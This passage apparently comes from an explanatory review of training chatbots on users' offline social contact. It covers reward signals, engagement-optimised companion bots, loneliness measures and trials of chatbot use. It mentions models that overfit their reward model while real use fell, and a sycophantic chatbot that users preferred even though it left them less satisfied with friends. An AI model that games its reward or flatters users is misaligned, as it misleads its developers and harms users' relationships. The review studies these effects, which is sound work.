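# Tracking users' offline social activity as a reward signal for conversational AI

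## The proposal and the reason for it

Millions of people use conversational AI systems, or chatbots, which hold open-ended conversations in text or speech. Some of that use is for company and personal advice. Time with a chatbot can replace time with other people, which researchers call displacement, and there is some evidence that this happens. One possible remedy is to track users' interaction with other people, in person or through a device, and use the result as a reward signal in training. The chatbot would then score well when its users keep up their contact with other people and badly when that contact declines.

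Nobody appears to have built a system that uses users' offline social activity as a reward signal for chatbots. Two papers from 2026 call for training chatbots on what happens to users later, and contact with other people is an obvious outcome to use.

### How a reward shapes a chatbot

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The trained model can continue almost any conversation, but it has no particular tendency to do so well. The developer then scores the model's replies and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward signal, and training pushes the model to increase it.

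Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Raters cannot judge every reply, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the developer fits the model so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B equals σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores. This makes whatever the raters liked more frequent, but it does not account for anything they could not see.

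### Signals taken inside the conversation

Raters are slow and expensive, and a company with a live product can get scores more cheaply from its own users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) described how Chai Research did this. Chai ran an app of chatbots that played friends, mentors and fictional characters. It trained its main reward model on conversation length, counting a reply as engaging if the user sent at least one more message after it (two more, in later tests). It trained other versions on whether the user pressed the button for a new reply, and on star ratings. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and the user saw the one with the highest score. Chai did not use the scores to update the chatbot's weights, so this was not yet training on engagement in the full sense.

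The reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%, and the best one raised the share of users still active on day 30 by about 30%. The model that predicted continued conversation lengthened chats by 23.6% and raised day-30 retention by 12.1%, while the one that predicted the absence of a retry lengthened them by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. The model that did better on conversation length therefore did worse on retention, though both are measures of engagement within the same app, and neither covers users' lives outside it.

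Chai's labelling rule counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, because no message followed it. A reply that persuaded a lonely user to close the app and ring a friend would get the same label as one that bored them.

Companion chatbots at much larger scale are still trained for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with public releases from July 2024 to April 2025. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these only to help choose training examples. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them and wishing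 them good night, so rewarding it directly favours flattery.

Meta judged each new version by a seven-day test on randomly assigned users. The stated goal of the process was to raise breadth, roughly the share of the week's periods in which a user was active, and depth, the amount of use among people who used the product. The strongest versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%.

Richer signals than these exist within a chat. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), also mostly at Meta, trained a model on users' follow-up messages. In a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, about 27% of user messages were second attempts that carried some feedback on the previous reply. The researchers used that feedback to produce better replies for the model to learn from. A developer can learn a good deal from such feedback about whether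 the reply was what the user wanted, but nothing about the rest of the user's week.

Two people might each talk to a companion chatbot for forty minutes every evening and rate it highly, though one still has a weekly football game and dinners with friends while the other has stopped answering friends' messages. Unless they mention this, their logs look the same, so no analysis of the logs can tell them apart. Retention is, if anything, misleading, since a person may come back every night because the chatbot helps or because they have nobody else to talk to.

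### The proposed loop

Training on contact would run as follows.

1. The model talks with a user. Say a man writes on Monday that he is dreading his sister's birthday on Saturday, and the model replies.
2. Some days later, the system measures his contact with other people, by asking him or by drawing on data from his phone.
3. The developer converts the measure into a number. If he usually spends four hours a week with friends and family and this week spent six, the number might be +2.
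4. The number updates the model. Replies that came before a rise become more likely, and replies that came before a fall become less likely.
5. The updated model talks with him and with everyone else, and the measuring starts again.

Meta already runs most of this process, in which it releases a model, collects data, retrains and releases again. The proposal changes the source of the reward signal and how long it takes to arrive. A user who writes again within ten minutes is reacting to something the model has just written. A week of offline social contact follows dozens of replies and is also affected by things like the weather, a cold or a deadline at work, which makes it hard to work out which reply deserves the credit, a problem known as credit assignment. Because each updated model produces the conversations that train the next one, an error in the reward signal also affects later models.

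### Proxy, validity, reliability

The number in step 3 is a proxy for contact, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. All reward signals are proxies, and training tends to find the cases where the proxy and the target diverge. Meta's twelfth version is a small, well-documented example. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with the usual 50 to 65%. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward, and afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

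How good a proxy is to begin with depends on its validity and reliability. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences rather than error. If users' scores have a variance of 10, and 4 of that comes from real differences in contact, reliability is 0.4. A measure can have one without the other. A count of text messages sent is nearly free of error, but it misses a three-hour dinner. Asking someone how connected they felt this month measures social connection more directly, but the answer may depend on how their day went.

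Three kinds of measure are available. Self-report questionnaires ask users how much contact they had, or how lonely they felt, over the past week or month. Diary prompts, also called experience sampling, are short questions sent during the day about what has just happened. Passive sensing uses a phone or wearable to record traces such as location, calls or nearby devices, with no action from the user.

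### The case for training on later outcomes

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they optimise for users' long-term well-being. They object that present training relies on whether raters and users approve of a reply when they read it. In matters such as relationships or hard decisions, the reply that pleases now may not be the one that helps. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer once, but repeated for weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies will not penalise that.

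The proposal includes opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the results to evaluate models, and would use them as training signals only after someone had validated them. That order is sensible but easy to skip. The proposal also includes three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first uses features of a single reply that psychology links to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective. The second uses models that predict the eventual outcome from a partial conversation, which gives the developer an estimate at every turn instead of one late result. The third compares whole conversations by their later results and favors those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

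The loop above needs real outcome labels, which are expensive to collect, although a predictive model could distribute its single delayed measurement across many replies. Anderson and colleagues state that such a model helps with credit assignment but does not determine what the outcome should be. Their examples include regret, progress toward goals and better relationship outcomes. They do not choose social contact as the target, so anyone who wants training to reward time with other people has to argue for that separately.

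They also respond to the objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and too invasive to train on. They accept that it is difficult, but reply that the alternative in use is training on engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. They ask for signals that are opt-in, minimal and privacy-preserving. Their criticism of current practice is fair, but it doesn't show that a noisy measure of contact would do better, since a bad new proxy can also steer a model wrong.

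Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, make a similar recommendation in *Long-term Measurements*, starting from safety testing. Most tests look at one conversation, but some harms only appear across many. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one sitting may be curious about the subject, while a user who does so once a week for ten weeks is more worrying, though the amount of text is about the same. Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to treat the chatbot as an intervention and measure its effects on people, as they would with a drug or a school programme. They suggest questionnaires that social scientists have already validated, including scales for social detachment.

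For training, they suggest turning long-term measures into "enforceable constraints or scalar feedback". Applied to social contact, scalar feedback would reward the model for every increase, such as moving a user from six hours with friends to seven, and then to eight. A constraint would instead set a floor. The developer would train for helpfulness as before, but reject changes that make users' contact fall below some level. Since the worry is that AI use displaces contact, a floor looks closer to what people want, and it gives the model less incentive to push the measure for its own sake.

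Mitchell and colleagues are cautious about having a model estimate a user's score from what the user types instead of using the questionnaire. They call such estimates weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts, and warn that a user's silence about a problem does not mean the problem is absent. A user may also be quiet because they are out with friends.

### What developers say they do

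In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says its models should support and respect users' real-world relationships, and adds emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. An automated grader scored the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as 97% compliant with the company's guidelines on more than a thousand deliberately difficult conversations about reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. A compliant reply is warm, tells the user that they deserve connection with other people too, and may ask why talking to people feels harder.

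This test measures only what the model writes. A model could pass it every time while its users see less of their friends. Encouraging replies could plausibly lead to more contact, but the published figures don't measure whether they do.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, has the same gap. In it, OpenAI commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Telling beneficial time from non-beneficial time would require knowing something about the rest of the user's day, and OpenAI concedes that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation. The evaluations OpenAI released with the post use written scenarios.

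A short search of published work found no developer that trains on users' offline contact, but this is weak evidence that none does, because companies disclose little about their reward signals. The nearest case is Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to predict 39 later behaviours of real users, combined a weighted selection of those predictions into one score, and trained the chatbot on it. Some of the behaviours come from usage logs, such as whether the user returns within a set number of days. Others come from a classifier that reads the user's later messages for signs such as a new insight or a report of having acted on something.

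"Having acted" might well include phoning a friend, but it is judged from what the user types to the chatbot. Slingshot ruled out training on a standard depression questionnaire because surveys burden users and many stop answering, whereas return visits are recorded automatically. Any questionnaire about social contact would have the same problem. Slingshot's simulations also give a reason to distrust return visits as a sign of benefit, because a score that rewarded only the user's agreement with the chatbot achieved 95% of the full mixture's gain in predicted retention.

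Slingshot measured social contact in a pilot study of 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* that participants' loneliness and social interaction improved. The pilot had no comparison group, so some participants would probably have improved anyway. Slingshot did not use the result as a training reward.

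## What it means to maintain human contact

Slingshot's pilot reported loneliness and social interaction as separate results, and they can move in opposite directions, since someone can see more people and feel lonelier. "Maintaining human contact" could mean keeping up any of five things:

- the time a person spends with other people
- the number of people they see or hear from
- the quality of those interactions, such as whether they enjoy them
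- the support available to them, meaning people they could turn to even if they rarely do
- how lonely they feel.

A developer has to choose among these, because training will favour whichever one the reward uses and may let the others slide.

### How researchers measure each one

The simplest way to measure time spent in social contact is to have people write it down. Langener, Bringmann and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context*, asked fifteen students to record every social interaction of more than five minutes for four weeks. An interaction counted only if both people acknowledged a shared relationship, conversed, and gave the exchange their attention. This definition includes conversations by text but excludes sitting next to a stranger on a train. The researchers could then add up each student's minutes face to face, on calls and in text conversations. Students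 also rated their interactions on an eleven-point scale for how much they had enjoyed them, how meaningful they were, how much they could be themselves, and whether the interactions had given them energy or drained it.

Counting people takes less effort. For *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on wellbeing and cognitive functioning*, a study of older adults, researchers asked how many contacts each person had in the past week in person, by telephone and over the internet. They excluded anyone the respondent lived with, so a live-in partner didn't count, even if the couple spent every evening together.

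The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale measures both how many people someone is in contact with and how much support they can get from them. James Lubben, a social-work researcher, developed the original scale for older adults in 1988, and PhenX Toolkit's *Social Support* (2016) gives the wording of the short version. Respondents answer the same three questions about relatives and about friends: how many they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help. "None" scores 0, one person 1, two people 2, three or four 3, five to eight 4, and nine or more 5. The total runs from 0 to 30. Researchers treat a score below 12 as a sign of risk for social isolation, but that cut-off comes from work with older people and may not mean the same for a 25-year-old.

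Two of the six questions concern contact, so up to 20 of the 30 points can come from people the respondent hasn't spoken to for months. A short text once a month counts as much as living together, and a person who goes from eight friends to five keeps the same score. A question about monthly contact is also slow to reflect a bad week. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial, changed the period to the past week and told respondents to include online friends.

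Researchers can also measure support separately. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who use companion chatbots, included the Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support as well as the Lubben scale and a loneliness scale.

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) reprints the 1980 version, which has twenty statements such as "I feel left out" and "There are people I can turn to". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores for the ten positive statements, so a higher total, up to 80, means more loneliness.

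Twenty statements are too many for a telephone survey, so Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three questions: how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. The answers are "hardly ever" (1), "some of the time" (2) and "often" (3), so totals range from 3 to 9. Researchers disagree on which score indicates loneliness. According to *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression*, a study protocol, they most often use a score above 4 or above 6.

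The long and short versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale do not measure quite the same thing. *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales* (Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues) argues that the long one mixes the feeling of loneliness with a judgement about one's social network. The study asked 352 people, in pairs who knew each other, to rate both themselves and the other person, which made it possible to correct for individual bias. After that correction, the three-question score had a correlation of 0.97 with the statement "I often feel lonely". A different set of three items, chosen to reproduce the full scale as closely as possible, correlated about equally strongly with loneliness (0.82) and with social support (−0.84). A user's score on the long scale can therefore improve because they have found someone to turn to, even if they feel as lonely as before.

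### How the five come apart

One hypothetical user is a woman who lives with her husband, two children and her mother, and often feels alone among them. Another is a retired man who lives by himself, has lunch with his sister on Sundays, plays chess with a friend on Wednesdays, and wants no more company than that.

| Measure | Woman in a full house | Man living alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with other people in a week | 45 | 7 |
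| People seen or heard from in a month | 9 | 2 |
| Average enjoyment of interactions (1 to 11) | 5 | 10 |
| Lubben scale (0 to 30; below 12 means at risk) | 13 | 6 |
| Three-item loneliness score (3 to 9) | 8 | 3 |

The woman does well on hours of contact, number of people and the Lubben scale, but badly on enjoyment and loneliness. The man's results are the reverse. Her total Lubben score also doesn't show that several relatives would help her in a crisis but she can talk about private matters with only one of them, a sister she phones.

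Surveys suggest that such people are common. Hughes and colleagues compared loneliness among 2,182 older Americans with factors such as whether they were married and whom they lived with. Each was related to loneliness in the expected direction, but none explained more than 5% of the variation. The survey did not record how often people saw their friends, so a direct measure of contact might explain more.

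Oe and Tadaka (2023), in *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, measured both social networks and loneliness in a postal survey of 1,115 Japanese people aged 65 and over. Those living alone had smaller networks, averaging 13.0 on the Lubben scale against 17.0 for those living with family. They were only slightly lonelier, averaging 6.3 against 5.6 on a version of the three-question scale that runs from 3 to 12. Given how widely the scores varied, roughly a third of the people living with family were probably lonelier than the average person living alone. Only a quarter of the questionnaires came back, and very isolated people may have been the least likely to reply.

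Loneliness may have separate social and emotional components. *Unmasking Nuances Affecting Loneliness* (Qirtas, Zafeiridi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes social loneliness, the lack of a network, from emotional loneliness, the lack of close relationships. Among 205 American students, it found 24 with only social loneliness and 19 with only emotional loneliness. But Qirtas and colleagues put feeling left out and isolated under social loneliness, while Maher and colleagues treat the same items as a measure of emotional loneliness. A developer who asked for a reward based on "emotional loneliness" could therefore get a measure of either kind.

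Hughes and colleagues describe loneliness as reflecting the gap between the relationships a person wants and those they have. People can close the gap by seeing more people or by wanting fewer relationships. A chatbot may also relieve the feeling directly, since participants in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) felt less lonely after daily sessions with one. Because loneliness could fall without someone meeting anybody, a loneliness score can't be the only target if the aim is to protect contact with other people.

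### Level, change and difference

Suppose the developer settles on hours with other people. There are still three quantities it could use. Let B be a user's weekly hours before they began using the chatbot, Y₁ their hours now, and Y₀ the hours they would have had now if they had never used it. Then:

- the level is Y₁
- the change is Y₁ − B
- the effect of the chatbot is Y₁ − Y₀.

Displacement means the effect is negative. The change equals the effect plus Y₀ − B, which reflects everything else that happened to the user in the meantime. Two more invented users show how much that term can matter.

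| User | Before (B) | Now (Y₁) | Now, without the chatbot (Y₀) | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager whose friends left for university | 20 | 12 | 11 | −8 | +1 |
| Newcomer settling into a city | 4 | 10 | 15 | +6 | −5 |

A reward based on change would be negative for the teenager, whom the model slightly helped, and positive for the newcomer, who would have made more friends without it. A reward based on level would be higher for the teenager, but only because he started with more friends. Loneliness scores have the same problem, since part of loneliness is a lasting trait. Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores a year apart, but they also mention the sociologist Robert Weiss's description of people who follow a partner from job to job and are content in one town and lonely in the next.

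Nobody can observe Y₀, a user's offline social activity without the chatbot, in a week when that user is using it. Switching the chatbot off for two weeks gives an approximation, but the user may have a holiday or the flu during that time, and friendships that faded over a year will not return in two weeks.

Researchers can estimate the average effect of AI use on human contact by comparing groups. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to either stop using AI for two weeks or carry on. Because assignment was random, the groups should be alike in other ways, so the difference in their contact estimates the effect. The estimate covers only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which may leave out those most attached to it. An average also doesn't show who loses contact.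 A mean loss of one hour a week could mean that everybody loses one hour or that one person in ten loses ten.

The comparison also depends on what "without it" means. A user without a chatbot might phone a friend or watch television. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to compare users of each version instead, which is how Meta already tests its AI characters. That would show whether the new version displaces more contact than the old one, though both might displace a lot.

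### Hard cases

Any target also has to work for people whose lives its designers didn't have in mind. A migrant may spend an hour every evening on a video call with parents and sisters abroad, and a measure that counts only face-to-face hours would miss all of it. A deaf user who keeps up friendships by text would score nothing on call minutes, and even a count of texting minutes could underestimate a conversation that runs in short messages all day. Both would score higher under the definition that Langener and colleagues used, so contact through a device has to count. It isn't a full substitute for contact in person, however, since the migrant's parents can comfort her over video but can't collect her child from school.

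Other cases are hard because of timing. A nurse on permanent nights sleeps while her friends are free, so her contact hours are low whatever the chatbot does. When she writes to it at four in the morning, it probably displaces little contact, because few of the people she might have called are awake. If she moves to day shifts, her contact will jump and the model will be rewarded for her new schedule. A new father's contact with friends may collapse in the month the baby arrives, while his chatbot use rises because he is up at night. The two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. It is also unclear whether time with the baby should count as contact, since he is hardly ever alone but an infant can't hold a conversation. A better measure of contact won't solve the timing problem. The developer would have to compare the nurse with other night workers and the father with other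 new parents.

A woman leaving an abusive partner wants less contact with him. Her total hours with other people may halve in a week, and her Lubben score may fall as she loses touch with his relatives. If the reward were hours of contact, the model would score better when she went back to him. Rewarding her ratings of relationship quality would instead favor her leaving, provided she could answer safely. A measure of available support comes closest to what she needs, which is somebody with a spare room. The system can't distinguish her from a user who is withdrawing from friends unless she explains or can exclude a person from the count.

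Some users want solitude. A novelist finishing a book might turn down every invitation for three months and enjoy it. Her loneliness score would correctly stay low, while any count of hours or people would fall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) measured the desire to connect with people separately from loneliness, and a developer would want both measures. Even with both, a developer couldn't be sure that a user's solitude was healthy, because depressed people often withdraw too, and a chatbot's easy company might itself weaken the desire for more demanding company.

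### Whether a developer may reward contact at all

These cases also bear on whether a developer should be doing this in the first place. The argument that it may can be set out in five premises:

1. Contact with other people is good for most users, in ways that a chatbot does not replace.
2. Using a chatbot can reduce that contact without the user intending it.
3. How the developer trains the chatbot affects how much contact it displaces.
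4. A developer may train its product to avoid harming the people who use it.
5. Measuring users' contact and rewarding the model for it is an acceptable way of doing so.

The evidence for premise 1 is mostly correlational. Oe and Tadaka cite studies linking loneliness and small networks in older people to depression and earlier death, but illness can also cause isolation by keeping people at home. Premise 2 depends on trials like the deactivation study. Premise 3 is plausible because Meta's training increased how much people used its characters. However, the published results don't show what people spent less time on as a result.

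Premise 4 is hard to reject, and OpenAI already acts on something like it. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reports that the company trains ChatGPT to encourage offline contact. Premise 5 goes much further by including what the user does afterward. It is the weakest of the five because it requires a measure accurate enough to train on and users who have agreed to its use.

Even if all five premises hold, they don't fully support the proposal. Premise 4 concerns harm that the chatbot causes, which here means displacing human contact. The argument therefore supports a constraint against reducing that contact, but not a reward for every extra hour of it. Rewarding extra hours would require another premise, such as that the user has asked for help in seeing people more.

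Without that request, the developer could be accused of paternalism, of imposing its own idea of a good life on people who may not share it. Anderson and colleagues, who argue for training on well-being, accept that such training can build in contested values and that a chatbot's pushback can become coercive. The value of contact is especially contested because people differ so much in how much of it they want. The standard scales already favor outgoing people. "I am an outgoing person" is one of the twenty UCLA statements, and one of the eight in the short version used in the 2025 chatbot trial. A shy person who answers "never" gets the maximum four points for loneliness on that item, however content they are.

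Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode, see brief reasons when the model challenges them, and be able to override it or switch it off. For contact, the user would set the target. The novelist could set no target, the migrant could count video calls, and the woman leaving her partner could exclude him. Someone who misses his brother could ask to see him twice a month, and the developer would score the model against that target and ignore the user's total hours. This answers the objection well for people who know what they want, but less well for a user who has come to want less contact as his social life has shrunk. If the developer overrode his target for his own good, it would face the same objection again.

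Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people, and they want auditors to examine those choices. If the form for setting a target starts at ten hours a week, many users will choose a number near ten. Developers also usually update one set of weights for everybody, so a reward based on the targets of users who want more company could change how the model talks to the novelist. Keeping the trained behaviour in a separate mode, as Anderson and colleagues propose, would limit the extent to which other people's targets are imposed on users who never set one.

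## What studies of chatbot users have found

The evidence that chatbots reduce their users' contact with other people is limited. In one randomised trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks had slightly more contact with others than people who gave it up for a day. Surveys link heavy chatbot use with less time with other people, but they can't show which leads to the other. A trial comparing chatbot styles found no measurable difference in the time users spent with other people.

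### Taking the chatbot away

The most direct test is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the trial with 625 regular ChatGPT users. The researchers asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to give them up for one day, then carry on as usual. The one-day break was meant to keep the comparison group from dropping out and to make the two groups' expectations more alike. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked ChatGPT's list of recent conversations for messages from other devices. Few participants were looking for company. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

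The researchers surveyed participants at the start, middle and end of the study about how often they interacted with others in person. In eleven daily diary prompts, they also asked how many people participants had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. The paper gives every result in standard deviations, which makes different scales comparable. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average.

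Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. Their in-person interactions rose by 0.18 in the surveys, and their daily interactions rose by 0.153 in the diary prompts. All three results are statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time if giving up AI made no difference. Time spent socialising rose by 0.13, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

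The researchers nevertheless report a significant increase in time spent socialising in the abstract. The significant result was the trend, with the gap between the groups widening by 0.024 standard deviations a day. Over two weeks that adds up to about 0.3, so an average of 0.13 is roughly what one would expect if the gap began near zero. Two weeks is too short to tell whether the gap would keep widening or level off once people had adjusted to life without AI.

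In the two-week group, 85.9% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. Money probably explains much of this difference, because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the one-day group only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group had the busiest social lives, those who remained would be more isolated on average than the original group, and the trial would overstate the benefit of giving up AI. If the loneliest people left, the trial would understate the benefit. The researchers reweighted the answers to account for the dropout and got similar estimates, though reweighting can only correct for characteristics they had recorded.

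Participants also knew they had given up AI, and someone earning $80 for doing so may be more likely to notice a chat with a colleague, and so to report it. On the other hand, about one in five people who finished the trial in the two-week group had used AI during the ban, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of giving it up completely. OpenAI paid part of the participants' compensation but had no role in the design or analysis.

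When asked how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the two-week group described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to people when they would otherwise have asked a chatbot, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. About 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions. The answers about turning to people show chatbots replacing help that people used to get from each other. If most of the loss of social contact happens this way, a developer who rewards contact only in companion apps will miss it.

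### Following users for longer

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity. Using the chatbots for companionship and confiding in them were each associated with less in-person time to about the same degree. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being. The researchers consider these results consistent with chatbot use displacing time with people.

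But the study measured time with other people only in the second survey, so it could not show whether contact had fallen over the previous year. It found that people who were talking to chatbots more at the time of that survey were also seeing other people less. Someone who had few friends and liked talking to fictional characters in both 2024 and 2025 would fit this pattern without having lost any contact. Asking the same question in both surveys would have measured any change and taken participants a few seconds.

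The question is also coarse. Respondents estimate how much time per day, on average over the past week, they spent with others face to face, choosing from six answers that range from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. Conversations with co-workers and classmates count, but calls and messages don't. A shop assistant who talks to colleagues and customers all day would choose the top answer even if they lost all their friends.

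Almost 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had lower well-being at the start, used the chatbots less intensively and were more often single, so comparing the averages from the two surveys is misleading. Mean life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who came back a year later, and some of that gap reflects who returned. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their models for each person's likelihood of returning, but they acknowledge that this can't remove bias from causes they did not measure.

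The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an observational study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Repeated surveys, unlike a single survey, can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use and loneliness were related in both directions. Folk told 404 Media, a technology news site, that this suggests a feedback loop, but he cautioned that other changes in people's lives could be making them lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots. He also thinks the finding is consistent with people talking to AI instead of someone who would have been better company. The survey is exploratory, and as the previous section explained, loneliness can change without any change in contact.

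### Why heavy use is hard to interpret

A randomised trial can still have this problem. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks in one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and for one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They measured contact with the adapted Lubben questions about the past week.

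The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The second result comes from a randomised trial, but the researchers assigned only the mode and the kind of conversation. Participants decided for themselves how much to talk, so heavy and light users may have differed in other ways, and the result does not show that heavy use does harm.

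Suppose a hundred people join the trial and twenty of them break up with a partner in the second week. They start talking to the chatbot for half an hour a day instead of ten minutes, and they see fewer friends because most of their friends were the partner's. At the end of the month, the heavy users have less social contact and feel lonelier than the light users, even if the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not help, because the break-ups came later. The researchers could only have removed this problem by assigning the amount of use.

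The deactivation trial varied AI use directly, though crudely, by assigning participants to go without it for either two weeks or one day. Giving up ChatGPT reduced loneliness more among participants who had been using it the longest, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more than others. Developers may therefore be unable to identify users at risk by looking for long sessions in their logs. However, the trial excluded people who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day and relied on participants' own estimates of their daily use, so it may have missed a real relationship between daily use and benefit.

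The lack of a difference between the assigned conditions also does not show whether using a chatbot is worse than using none, because every condition involved one. With about 330 people in each mode, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is how much loneliness fell in the deactivation trial.

### Changing how the chatbot talks

For a developer choosing between versions of a model, the useful trials compare one chatbot with another.

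Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared three versions of a chatbot in a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. All three used the same underlying model with different instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version questioned the user's view. Participants who used a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship or how to deal with a bad habit. A fourth group used no chatbot.

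Participants who talked to the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). The groups did not differ measurably in how much time they reported spending with others (0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.72). The researchers conclude that the sycophantic chatbot changed how people saw their relationships but not what they did. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

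A reward based on hours with other people would score these two versions nearly the same, even though one left users less satisfied with their friends and families. A reward based on satisfaction would score them differently. Satisfaction may also change before behaviour does, since a person who comes to enjoy their friends' company less may well see them less a year later, but the trial was too short to test this.

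A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how that might happen. After one conversation about a personal problem, those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem. They also felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough. If they then didn't ring the friend, that would be displacement, but the researchers measured people's expectations, not whether they rang anyone.

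The finding on time is limited because every user had the same number of conversations. The trial therefore did not test what may be the most important route to displacement, in which people enjoy a chatbot so much that they use it for longer. Meta's training did increase the use of its AI characters, and a chatbot can take time from friends in this way even if no single conversation discourages anyone from calling them. The model also kept no memory between conversations, unlike many companion apps. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, which the researchers had planned to measure but not as one of their main tests. Dropout was 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the group without a chatbot, and the researchers report no significant difference across conditions.

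In another experiment by the same researchers, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. A developer who trained on users' preferences would therefore choose the version that made users less satisfied with other people. This supports Anderson and colleagues' view that training should take account of later outcomes, whether or not social contact is the right outcome to use.

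### When a chatbot helps with loneliness

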